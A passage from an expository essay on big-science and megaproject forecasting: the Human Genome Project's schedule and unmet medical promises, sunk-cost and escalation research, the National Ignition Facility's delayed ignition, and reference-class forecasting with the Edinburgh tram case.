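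Astronauts practiced docking, spacewalks and two-week stays in orbit on ten Gemini flights in 1965 and 1966. Four crewed Apollo flights tested the equipment before the landing. The schedule also had some slack. A fire on the ground killed three astronauts in January 1967 and stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months, but NASA still met its deadline.

### The genome plan of 1990

When the genome project officially began in 1990, biologists had read about 5 million of the 3 billion letters, or bases, in human DNA. The longest complete genome published by then belonged to a virus and had 170,000 letters. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), by NIH and the Department of Energy, set out a plan to read the rest of the human genome over about 15 years for about $200 million a year.

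The plan depended on a large fall in cost. Each finished letter of DNA sequence cost $2 to $5, so the genome's 3 billion letters would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, at least twice the whole budget. The planners therefore decided not to sequence even one whole human chromosome until the cost fell to 50 cents a letter, or $1.5 billion for the genome. They warned that it was "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would be enough.

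Meanwhile, the project's scientists would make two kinds of map. A genetic map shows how often parents pass on two markers together. Markers are one centimorgan apart if they separate 1 percent of the time. A physical map shows the distance between landmarks, which are short stretches of DNA that occur only once in the genome. Any laboratory could look for the same landmarks in its own samples, so scientists could check each other's maps. The maps also helped researchers find disease genes, so they would have been useful even if sequencing had stayed too expensive.

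| Measure | Target set in 1990 for 1995 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | Markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart | 1 centimorgan apart in September 1994 |
| Physical map | A landmark every 100,000 letters, or about 30,000 in all | 52,000 landmarks by October 1998 |
| Cost of sequencing | 50 cents a letter | About 50 cents in October 1998, under 9 cents in 2002 |

In June 2000 Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, said it had met every milestone on schedule or early. That is fair by the revised plan of 1993, which allowed until 1998 to place 30,000 landmarks on the physical map. By the original 1990 plan, the genetic map was early, but the physical map and the cost target appear to have been late, perhaps by as much as three years. The project's managers said they revised the plan because of unexpected progress, but the revision also gave the slower parts more time.

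Later accounts also made the fall in sequencing costs look larger. Collins told Congress in *The Future of Genomics* (2003) that sequencing one letter of DNA had cost $10 in 1990, two to five times the figure in the original plan.

### Three percent done at half time

In May 1998 CBS News reported that the Human Genome Project was halfway through its schedule but had decoded only about 3 percent of human DNA. At that rate it would have taken 250 years. But the planners had always meant to do most of the sequencing late, so capacity was a better guide to when the project would finish than the percentage completed. In 1998 the project could sequence about 90 million letters of DNA a year, enough to finish in 33 years. By late 2002 it could sequence more than 1.4 billion a year, enough to cover the whole genome in a little over two years.

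The genome planners said that most of the progress would come at the end. Managers of a failing program can say the same, but the genome planners had better grounds because their method worked and its cost was falling.

That same month the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, which made sequencing machines, announced a rival project. Perkin-Elmer and TIGR's *Perkin-Elmer, Dr. Craig Venter, and TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company* (1998) promised to "substantially complete" the sequence in three years. The new company, later named Celera, expected to spend $300 million, according to Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998).

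Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so both teams had to break up the DNA, read the fragments and put them back in order by matching their overlaps. The public project first cut the DNA into pieces of about 150,000 letters and worked out where each one belonged in the genome. It then broke up and read each piece separately. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up the whole genome at once. This saved time but made the fragments much harder to put in order, because human DNA contains many nearly identical stretches, and fragments that seem to overlap may come from different places.

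In October 1998 the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. It also added an interim goal of producing a "working draft", rougher than the finished sequence and covering at least 90 percent of the genome, by the end of 2001. It later moved the draft's deadline up to 2000.

NHGRI attributed the new finishing date to a year of planning. But in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian acknowledge that Celera's private effort and better machines both spurred the public project. These two causes are hard to separate because both teams used the same new machine, which Celera's parent company had developed.

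Celera announced its own version of the genome after about 25 months. Critics argued that it could not have met its three-year target without the public project's data, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* If they were right, Celera's success does not show that a private company could have met the target alone.

### What "complete" meant

The two teams announced their results together at the White House on June 26, 2000. The event celebrated "the completion of the first survey of the entire human genome", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000). Collins said the public project had mapped 97 percent of the genome and sequenced 85 percent of that, or about 82 percent of the whole.

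That was less than the 90 percent promised for the draft, though the project had originally given itself until the end of 2001 to reach it. According to BioWorld, the draft did cover 90 percent of the part of the genome that contains most of the genes. People who quoted the 90 percent figure without mentioning that it applied only to this part made the draft sound more complete than it was. Collins admitted in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that he had been "somewhat embarrassed" at the ceremony, because the scientists still had a lot of analysis to do and would not publish their paper for another eight months.

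| Date | Announcement | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Working draft | About 82 percent of the genome, with about 150,000 gaps |
| April 2003 | Project complete | 99 percent of the gene-containing part, or about 92 percent of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps |
| 2022 | Gapless sequence | Every chromosome except the Y |
| 2023 | Y chromosome | The last chromosome |

The 2003 sequence beat the project's target of finishing 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome. Genome Biology's *Human genome project completed* (2003) nevertheless described it as "not completely complete". The sequence still lacked 8 percent of the whole genome, mostly long repeats. Short fragments from these regions look so alike that nobody could tell where they belonged. A different group of scientists filled the gaps with newer machines that read thousands of letters at a time.

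The 1990 plan promised "the complete sequence of human DNA" by 2005. Taken literally, that promise was met in 2022, 17 years late. The literal reading seems too strict, because the regions missing in 2003 contain few genes and the project had published its narrower standard years before it finished. Still, the sequence called "complete" in 2003 covered less than the 1990 plan had promised.

The Human Genome Project finished two years early only if the count starts in 1990. Congress first funded it in fiscal 1988, and planners treated the years until 1990 as time to get organized. Measured from the first funding, the project took about fifteen and a half years, almost exactly what planners had predicted.

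### The medical promises

At the White House ceremony, President Clinton said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Venter said research based on the sequence might bring cancer deaths down "to zero during our lifetimes". Neither gave a date, and Collins later said the president was wise not to.

In 2010, Collins published his old forecasts for that year and judged that all six had come true, with some caveats.

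| Forecast for 2010 | Record |
|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | Met, though the tests predicted most common diseases poorly |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | Met, partly with methods that already existed, such as frequent colonoscopies |
| Many primary-care providers begin to practice genetic medicine | Doubtful |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available and fiercely debated | Largely met in richer countries |
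| US ban on genetic discrimination | Partly met by a 2008 law on health insurance and employment, which does not cover life insurance |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | Met |

Several of these forecasts were easy to meet. Tests for inherited breast and colon cancer were already available in 2000, and nobody expected equal access within ten years. The forecast about primary care required only that many providers "begin". Even so, about a decade later the geneticist Laura Hercher told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that doctors' training in genetics was still "well short of the goal".

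Collins said he was reproducing the list word for word, but he showed a different version two months later. In place of the ban on discrimination, the slide in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (2010) has "reasonably effective federal legislative solutions" to discrimination and privacy, which is easier to satisfy. The list also omits some of his other forecasts, such as his expectation, reported by GEN, that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010. American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017.

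Collins counted all six forecasts as correct, but he wrote in the same article that the project's effects on clinical medicine had been "modest" and that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Specific forecasts can therefore all come true while the larger promise remains unfulfilled.

His forecasts for 2020 were more specific, and he did worse.

| Forecast for 2020 | Record |
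|---|---|
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases coming onto the market | Largely missed |
| Cancer treatment precisely targeted to each tumor's molecular fingerprint | Met for some cancers and some patients |
| Genetic testing to choose drugs is standard practice for many medicines | Missed; testing before prescription was still "relatively rare", a specialist told GEN |
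| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | Missed; doctors still diagnosed it mainly from symptoms |
| A technique for replacing DNA suggests that changing inherited genes could be safe | Missed; a different technique, CRISPR, took over, and experts still considered it unsafe for embryos |

At a press briefing published by the White House (2000), Collins had also predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in another 15 or 20 years. That had not happened by 2020 either. He forecast an average life span of 90 years for 2030. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024, so it would have to rise by about 11 years between 2024 and 2030.

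He was too pessimistic about the technology. According to GEN, he expected the cost of sequencing a person's genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, but the sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014.

In 2010 Collins explained the slow medical progress by saying that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. That may be true here, but it is a weak defense, because any disappointment can be called short-term. Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) reports that he also said, more frankly, that many of the early predictions had been hyped too soon.

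### Why the sequence did not lead straight to cures

Some rare diseases result from a fault in a single gene. Around 2000, researchers expected common diseases to involve more genes, but still a manageable number. Collins and his coauthors expected five to ten genes for diabetes, "and perhaps more". Researchers have since linked diabetes, high blood pressure and many other common conditions to hundreds of variants each, most with very small effects.

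Suppose a disease has 100 risk variants. Each person has an even chance of carrying any one of them, and each variant multiplies the risk by 1.1. A typical person carries 50 variants and has a 10 percent chance of becoming ill. One more variant raises that to only 11 percent. About 3 percent of people carry 60 or more. Someone with 60 has a risk of 10 percent × 1.1¹⁰, or about 26 percent, and will still probably never get the disease.

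A test for one of these variants is almost useless to a patient, and even a test for all of them gives only a probability. A drug also has no single fault to correct. Many of the variants lie far from any gene with a known role in the disease, so researchers have to work out what each one does before they can look for a treatment.

Knowing the cause of a disease is often not enough to treat it, even when only one gene is involved. Collins and others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, before the genome project began. A drug combination that works well for most patients reached the market thirty years later.

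### The critics and the late benefits

In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), Joyner and Paneth argued that the genome project's medical promises had failed because the assumptions behind them were wrong. They found no effect of the project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health. Genetic scores often predicted disease no better than family history, income or measurements made with "a tape measure and a bathroom scale". In trials, patients did no better when doctors used genetic tests to set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A review of 18 studies found that telling people about their genetic risks did not change their behavior.

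Life expectancy is a fair test of Clinton's promise, which covered most diseases, but it is a demanding one, because a cure for a rare disease barely changes the national average. Joyner and Paneth conceded that sequencing had helped doctors evaluate patients with rare diseases and that gene therapy had produced impressive results in a few of them, at enormous cost.

Supporters reply that the benefits came later than promised and often in other areas. Cancer is their best-known example, though some of the evidence is weak. In his 2010 review, Collins cited the drugs trastuzumab and imatinib, but the first was on sale and the second was in clinical trials before the draft sequence appeared. Melanoma is a better example. In 2002, British scientists using the new sequence to search tumors for mutations found that most melanomas had a fault in the BRAF gene. The first drug aimed at that fault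 reached patients in 2011.

Gene editing is the clearest link from the genome sequence to a treatment. People with sickle-cell disease make faulty adult hemoglobin, but they are less ill if their bodies keep making the fetal kind. In 2007 and 2008, researchers compared the DNA of many people, using a catalog of common variants built on the genome sequence. They linked fetal hemoglobin levels to the gene BCL11A, which helps stop its production after birth. Casgevy, which British and American regulators approved in late 2023, edits a patient's blood stem cells to reduce the activity of BCL11A.

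Joyner and Paneth had objected that such comparisons were not giving drug companies useful targets. Casgevy is a counterexample, but one treatment at about $2.2 million per patient is far from a revolution. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug designed for his specific mutation. His condition improved, but nobody yet knows how many patients could receive such custom treatments.

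These results weaken the claim that the medical promises were empty, but they don't show that the predicted dates were right. Casgevy arrived twenty years after the sequence was finished, and it treats a disease whose genetic cause scientists had known for decades.

### What the two successes had in common

Apollo and the genome project shared several features that the failed programs mostly lacked. One was that outsiders could tell whether each had reached its goal. They could see whether astronauts returned from the Moon, and they could check the genome sequence against a published limit on errors. Nobody could test the Fifth Generation planners' hope for nearly human intelligence in this way.

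Each program also started with a route that was likely to work. The genome planners did not know how far costs would fall, but they could already sequence DNA, and the project used the same basic chemistry until the end. If costs had stayed high, it would have needed more money or time, but not a discovery that might never come. Adding machines could also speed up the work. Fusion researchers in 1951, by contrast, did not know whether their method could work.

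The interim measures were hard to fake. Two spacecraft either docked or didn't, and the public genome project put its data online every 24 hours, so rivals could check it for mistakes. Percentages were easier to manipulate, since "90 percent" was used to mean different things, but anyone with the data could work out what each percentage covered.

Governments also kept funding both programs. Apollo's funding held up until the landing was within reach, and the genome project's grew in the late 1990s. The genome project was cheap enough to protect from cuts, taking about 1.25 percent of the National Institutes of Health budget in 1998. But steady funding may be partly a result of success, since legislators find it easier to support a program that keeps showing progress.

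None of this guarantees success. ITER has a measurable target and partners who kept paying, but it is many years late. An organization's skill doesn't explain the difference either, since NASA forecast 581 Shuttle flights less than three years after the first Moon landing.

The best comparison is between two promises made within the genome project, a sequence and a medical revolution. Many of the same people made both, so differences in talent or politics cannot easily explain why only the sequence was delivered on time. For the sequence, they had a definition of success, a working method and a cost they could track, but they had no agreed test of success for the medical revolution and no known way to get from most disease variants to a treatment.

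## Why failing programs are hard to stop, and when persistence pays

Nobody ever had to announce that the genome project's medical promises had failed, because there was no agreed test for them. But even when a program clearly misses its goal, the people who could stop it often have good reasons of their own to keep going. Continuing lets them put off admitting a large loss and leaves some chance that the program will work after all.

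### What each party would lose

A program's scientists usually understand its problems best, but many have built their careers on its method. Someone who has spent fifteen years on one kind of reactor cannot easily start again in another field. Scientists also know which improvements they haven't tried, so when they ask for one more experiment, they often sincerely believe it is worth doing.

Managers may continue a failing program to protect their reputations. Suppose a program needs another $500 million for a 10 percent chance of a result worth $2 billion. That chance is worth only $200 million, so the government should stop. But a manager who stops will certainly have a failure on record, while one who continues may succeed or change jobs before the money runs out. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) points out that supporting a bad project can be irrational for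 a company but rational for the manager in charge.

Contractors are often paid whether or not the work succeeds, as the nuclear aircraft's engine makers were. They can also gain by spending quickly. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. He said that by the time anyone challenged the license, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

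Legislators compare local benefits with national costs. If a useless program costs $1 billion a year, canceling it saves the average congressional district about $2.3 million. A district where the program spends $100 million would lose far more than it saved, so its representative will probably vote to continue. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton of Alabama defended a canal that ran partly through his state, saying that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

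A sponsor who approved a program may lose people's trust by stopping it. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) told 602 people about someone who had to decide whether to finish a product after a competitor launched a better one. Participants then chose how much of their own money to entrust to that person. On average, they entrusted 60 percent if the person had chosen to finish the product and 47 percent if the person had stopped. In a separate experiment, people rated an executive who persisted as more honest and caring, but not clearly more competent.

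These incentives reinforce one another. A legislator who wants to know whether a program can still succeed has to ask its managers, who ask the scientists and contractors. All of them would lose something by giving a pessimistic answer.

### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

Psychologists have tested whether people persist even without such incentives. A sunk cost is money that nobody can recover, and escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it.

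In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive at a struggling company and give $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. The students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. According to Armstrong and colleagues, students whose division had done badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, while students whose division had done well gave it 46.0 percent. Other students, who learned that someone else had made the first choice, gave a failing division much less.

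Armstrong and colleagues object that the students did not have enough information to tell which division was the better investment. Staw's experiment therefore showed that responsibility changed people's decisions, but not that it made those decisions worse.

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent to finish. In another group, only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million to start such a plane. In a further test, students who had already "spent" the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among those who had not. Sunk costs may therefore distort the forecasts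 that sponsors use to decide whether to continue.

Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might simply sound inferior to a $10 million one, so they raised the price of starting to $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students agreed. But students in the first group could get a $10 million plane by paying $1 million more, and nobody in the other groups could, so some of the difference between the groups may have been sensible.

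Their theater experiment avoids this problem. They sold season tickets at either full price or a discount, chosen at random. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while those who had received a discount used 3.3. The difference had disappeared by the second half.

### Whether the results hold up

Staw's result has been hard to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues adapted his materials to advertising and product design and tested 365 students. Across seven comparisons, students reinvested an average of 54 percent after bad results and 55 percent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), used Staw's own scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Their participants gave more money to successful projects, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. However, the researchers did not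 ask participants to justify that choice briefly, as Staw's students had done, and doing so may have strengthened the students' commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is stronger. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found a clear effect. It was larger among students and young people, and economic training did not reliably reduce it. Most of those studies appeared before researchers routinely registered their plans in advance, so unpublished null results could have made the average effect too high.

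The sunk cost effect also appears when people can lose something real. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one, and 23 percent kept the worse ticket. About a third of that effect came from people's general tendency to value what they already own.

These experiments show that some people persist for bad reasons even when they have no job or election to lose, but they cannot show how strongly governments do so. A student decides alone in a few minutes, while a government program involves thousands of people over many years. Experienced officials may be less prone to the bias than students, but they face the pressures that the experiments left out.

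Governments change leaders, so the person deciding whether to stop a program may not be the one who approved it. Kennedy, for example, had not started the nuclear aircraft program he canceled in 1961. Kenneth Dunegan, a management researcher, tested in a working organization whether it helps to give later decisions to someone other than the original decision-maker, and found conditional support. Holding people accountable for their choices is a less certain remedy. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists a 2021 attempt that failed to reproduce a well-known finding about accountability.

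### Why being nearly finished is a difficult argument

Ignoring sunk costs doesn't always mean stopping. Suppose a program has spent $9 billion and needs $6 billion more to produce something worth $12 billion. The sponsor will lose $3 billion by finishing and $9 billion by stopping, so finishing is better, even though the program should never have begun.

This reasoning can fail when the program underestimates the remaining cost. If it spends the $6 billion and then needs another $6 billion, the same reasoning supports continuing again. After three such rounds, it has spent $27 billion on something worth $12 billion and still needs $6 billion to finish. Each decision looked right at the time because it relied on the program's own forecast. A sponsor should therefore check both the current estimate of the remaining cost and how much that estimate has fallen since the last review.

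### Ways to avoid a verdict

A program's leaders can also put off the question of failure by changing what people judge it by.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New goal | By 1987 SDI's planners aimed to stop part of a Soviet attack instead of making missiles obsolete |
| New measure | NASA priced Shuttle flights for the space station at their marginal cost, less than a fifth of the average |
| New baseline | ITER's start is nine years late by the 2016 plan and eighteen years late by the 2006 plan |
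| New name | SDI became the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization in 1993 |
| Spin-offs | The AEC said the nuclear aircraft program had produced valuable knowledge for the space program |

All of these changes can be reasonable, and sponsors can still hold the program to account if they keep reporting results against both the original promise and the new one.

### How to test a spin-off claim

Large programs hire many skilled people, so almost any such program will produce something useful. Judging a program fairly requires estimating what would have happened to its inventions, and to the money, without it.

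Suppose a $10 billion program produces an alloy that saves manufacturers $500 million a year. Without the program, they would have spent $300 million to develop the same alloy four years later. The program deserves credit for four years of savings and the $300 million, or $2.3 billion in all, but not for everything the alloy will ever save. Some popular claims credit a program with inventions that are older than the program itself, as when people attribute Teflon and Velcro to NASA.

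The sponsor then has to compare that $2.3 billion with what the $10 billion could have bought elsewhere. If the aim was better alloys, funding materials research directly would probably have produced more of them. Supporters of the Fifth Generation project point to the engineers it trained. The project cost about $417 million and nearly 200 Japanese researchers worked at ICOT, so if training them had been the main benefit, it would have cost about $2 million per researcher. Counting 2,000 engineers, including those at partner companies, would reduce that to about $200,000 each, which is much easier to defend.

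The hardest part of judging spin-offs is deciding what to compare them with. Defenders of big programs argue that politicians will pay for a bomber or a Moon landing but would never have given the same money to materials research. This is often true, and in that case the spin-offs should be compared with whatever the government would have done with the money instead, which might have been a different weapon or a tax cut. It also means that nobody chose the program for its spin-offs, so they are weak evidence that its planners can keep their next promise.

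### A missed deadline that ended in success

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) shows why stopping after a missed deadline can be a mistake. The government built NIF, a giant laser at the Livermore laboratory, mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule, and the rest of the capsule collapses, compressing its deuterium and tritium fuel. If the center gets hot enough, fusion there heats the surrounding fuel and the reaction spreads.

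NIF opened in 2009, seven years late and at about three times its original budget. Its scientists planned to reach ignition, which they defined as releasing more fusion energy than the laser delivered, by the end of September 2012. Computer models suggested that they could. By the deadline, their best shot had released less than 3 kilojoules, under a five-hundredth of the energy needed for ignition.

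Outside reviewers advised the laboratory to find out why the models were wrong before making more attempts at full performance, but they did not recommend giving up. In 2013 a National Research Council panel judged that NIF was unlikely to reach ignition within the next several years, though the council still supported the research. The government adopted a three-year plan and gave more of the laser's time to other weapons research. In 2016 Energy Department reviewers were still unsure whether NIF could ever reach ignition with its existing laser.

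Meanwhile, the scientists changed the experiment a few parts at a time.

| Date | Main changes | Fusion energy | Share of laser energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Original design | Under 3 kilojoules | Under 0.2% |
| 2014 | Stronger early laser pulse, for a steadier collapse | 26 kilojoules | 1.4% |
| 2017 | Diamond capsule instead of plastic, less gas in the cylinder | 54 kilojoules | 3% |
| August 2021 | Larger capsule, narrower filling tube, more efficient cylinder | 1.35 megajoules | 70% |
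| December 2022 | Thicker capsule wall, 8 percent more laser energy | 3.15 megajoules | 154% |
| April 2025 | Further improvements | 8.6 megajoules | 413% |

NIF reached its goal ten years late. The goal was narrow because it didn't count the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity the laser uses per shot. Even the 2025 result returned only about 3 percent of that, so NIF is still far from showing that laser fusion can supply power.

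### Telling a slow program from a hopeless one

The trend in NIF's results would have misled a reviewer. Its record for fusion energy roughly doubled between 2014 and 2017, and at that pace it would have matched the laser energy only in the mid-2030s. The record then rose much faster because fusion heats the fuel, which causes more fusion. Below a certain point the heat escapes too quickly for this to matter much, but near that point a small improvement makes an enormous difference. The same effect magnified small flaws, and when the scientists tried to repeat the August 2021 shot, they got about half as much energy at best.

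Reviewers in 2016 had better evidence than the trend. NIF's scientists could measure how each capsule's collapse had gone wrong, and several of their corrections had raised the energy released. Secret underground tests in the 1980s also gave reason to think that ignition was physically possible. In those tests, American scientists had driven fusion capsules with radiation from nuclear explosions, and officials later said the results had settled basic doubts. The tests reportedly used far more energy than NIF's laser could deliver, so they did not show that NIF was powerful enough.

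This kind of evidence can justify more research but not a promised completion date. TFTR and JET also made well-measured progress with a method physicists increasingly understood, but neither reached breakeven. NIF is a famous example of persistence because it worked, and people are less likely to remember similar programs that continued for another ten years and failed.

A reviewer also has to ask whether success would still be useful. The nuclear aircraft's engineers had run jet engines on reactor heat by 1961, but missiles could already do the bomber's job. In NIF's case, there was still a need to study nuclear weapons without testing them.

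### Paying a little to find out

A program that is too risky to fund in full may still be worth continuing on a smaller scale. Suppose finishing a program would cost $3 billion, success would be worth $10 billion, and the chance of success is 10 percent. Finishing it would lose $2 billion on average.

Now suppose that $200 million of research would first show whether the main obstacle can be solved. There is a 15 percent chance of an encouraging answer, which would raise the chance of success to 60 percent. Finishing would then be worth $3 billion on average. If the answer is discouraging, the chance of success falls to about 1 percent and the sponsor stops. The research is worth 15 percent of $3 billion, or $450 million, which is $250 million more than it costs. Economists call this option value, because the sponsor is paying for the right to decide later with better information.

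A small program can also keep a skilled team together, which may be cheaper than hiring and training a new one. But the argument is weaker if the research is unlikely to settle anything, or if another laboratory will soon answer the question.

NIF fits this argument only loosely, because running it cost more than $300 million a year. But the government wanted the laser for weapons research anyway, so the extra cost of pursuing ignition was much smaller than the whole budget. A program with no other use for its equipment would have to justify its full budget.

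Option value also depends on whether the sponsor is willing to stop. If legislators and contractors would keep the example program going after discouraging results, the $200 million of research would change nothing, and the average loss would rise from $2 billion to $2.2 billion.

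## Using past projects and staged funding to correct a forecast

A sponsor who doubts a program's own forecast can compare it with one based on the record of similar projects, a method called reference-class forecasting. Sponsors can also limit what a bad forecast costs them by releasing money in stages.

### From an estimate to a budget

The forecaster chooses a reference class, meaning a set of finished projects similar to the new one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, recommend at least 20 to 30. The forecaster works out how far each project overran its estimate, after inflation, and ranks the overruns from smallest to largest. Half of the projects stayed within the middle figure. If the new project is typical, adding that percentage to its estimate gives it an even chance of staying within budget. For an 80 percent chance, the forecaster goes four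 fifths of the way up the list. The added percentage is called an uplift:

budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

Britain adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, using uplifts from Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) recalculated them. For a railway with an estimated cost of £1 billion, they give these budgets:

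| Chance of staying within budget | 2004 uplift | 2004 budget | 2020 uplift | 2020 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £1.40 billion | 19% | £1.19 billion |
| 80% | 57% | £1.57 billion | 60% | £1.60 billion |

The 2004 figures came from only 46 rail projects, and the 2020 figures from 355. With the larger sample, the uplift needed for an even chance of staying within budget fell by half, but the uplift for an 80 percent chance hardly changed. Both sets are for estimates made at the final decision to build. For a railway's first outline business case, the 2020 uplift for an 80 percent chance is 121 percent, which would turn a £1 billion estimate into a £2.21 billion budget.

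The last step is asking whether the new project is safer or riskier than the past projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, allows a lower uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors. A plan to manage the risks well isn't enough, because nobody has tested it yet.

### Edinburgh's trams

The engineering firm Arup made the first recorded use of the uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh for the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup calculated that the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. It thought these figures were probably still too low because planning was at an early stage.

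In 2005 the team planning Edinburgh's tram network still claimed to be more than 95 percent certain of staying within its funding, although data available at the time suggested a 20 percent risk of exceeding it. A later risk analysis, based on experts' judgments, set aside a contingency of only 15 percent for a 90 percent chance of success. The tram cost 52 percent more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. It also opened five years late and was smaller than originally intended, according to Holyrood's *'Litany of avoidable failures' on Edinburgh trams, inquiry concludes* (2023).

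The 52 percent overrun fell between the two British uplifts for rail, so past projects were a better guide than the team's own analysis. But the comparison makes the uplifts look more accurate than they were, since the full network would have cost more. Flyvbjerg, who had helped develop the method, also had an interest in the result. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, the public inquiry mainly blamed the construction contract, whose terms led to disputes and stopped work. Nobody could have predicted those disputes from a list of past overruns, but the list did include projects that had gone wrong in other ways.

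### Whether forecasts improved

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared British projects before and after the change. The average overrun was 38 percent in an earlier review of 50 public projects and 5 percent in 39 large transport projects approved after 2003. Of the later projects, 62 percent finished within budget, compared with a target of 50 percent. Planners in the United States used computer simulations instead and aimed for 70 percent, but only 53 percent of their projects finished within budget.

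Much of the British improvement may reflect larger budgets. A project that costs £1.38 billion is 38 percent over a budget of £1 billion but only 5 percent over a budget of £1.31 billion. The larger budget is a more accurate forecast, but the project costs the same. Park also counted only completed projects, and the two British groups contained different kinds of work. Individual projects after 2003 still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

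Tests on past data avoid some of these problems. Researchers in Turkey calculated uplifts from three quarters of 420 public buildings and used them to predict the costs of the rest. The uplifts improved on conventional estimates and worked best before design began. Once designs were finished, some other statistical methods did better. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, also found that the method predicted both cost and time better than two common alternatives.

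*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and finds mixed evidence for the method. In a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have screened out some good dams as well as bad ones, with no overall economic gain. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives even though its planners had used the method. This case shows that an uplift can't make up for bad management, but it doesn't refute the method, because one project in five should exceed a budget that has an 80 percent chance of being enough.

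Promoters can also defeat the method by lowering the original estimate. If a promoter cuts a £1 billion estimate to £800 million, a 57 percent uplift produces a budget of £1.26 billion instead of £1.57 billion, so someone independent has to check the estimate first. With a generous budget, contractors may also spend the reserve simply because it is there. Sponsors can reduce that temptation by holding the reserve themselves.

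### When a few disasters dominate the average

Cost overruns on the technology projects in Flyvbjerg's data have a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Among the 5,303 such projects in the British update, the median project was exactly on budget, but the average overrun was 42 percent, even after the analysts left out the most extreme 5 percent at each end.

Suppose ten projects have budgets of £10 million each. Nine finish on budget and the tenth costs £52 million, which is 420 percent over, so the average overrun is 42 percent. A manager who adds 42 percent to every budget will have too much money in nine cases and far too little in the tenth. If an eleventh project with the same budget costs £210 million, the average jumps to 220 percent, while the median project is still on budget. The average from a small group of past projects therefore depends heavily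 on whether the group includes an extreme overrun.

The average is still the right figure for a sponsor who has to pay for all the projects. In the example, the first ten projects cost £142 million in total, but a sponsor who budgeted the middle result for each would have only £100 million. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) made this point in reviewing the British update, and warned that leaving out the extreme cases could hide the risk of another one.

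Flyvbjerg and Budzier likewise want forecasters to keep projects with extreme overruns in the reference class. Of 63 light rail projects, 6 percent overran by 143 percent or more. They say such overruns typically come from several ordinary problems at once rather than a single freak event, and that managers can learn from these problems.

### Choosing a class for something new

Forecasters have to trade similarity against numbers. A narrow class contains more relevant projects but may be too small to show how often things go badly wrong. Even when there are plenty of past projects, more than one class may seem reasonable. A new railway signalling system, for example, is both a rail project and an information technology project. If planners expect it to take ten years, the British update gives these forecasts:

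| Reference class | Projects | Even chance of finishing within | 80% chance of finishing within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, worldwide | 133 | 12 years | 16 years |
| Information technology, worldwide | 1,318 | 10 years | 16 years |
| Information technology, Britain | 36 | 15 years | 24 years |

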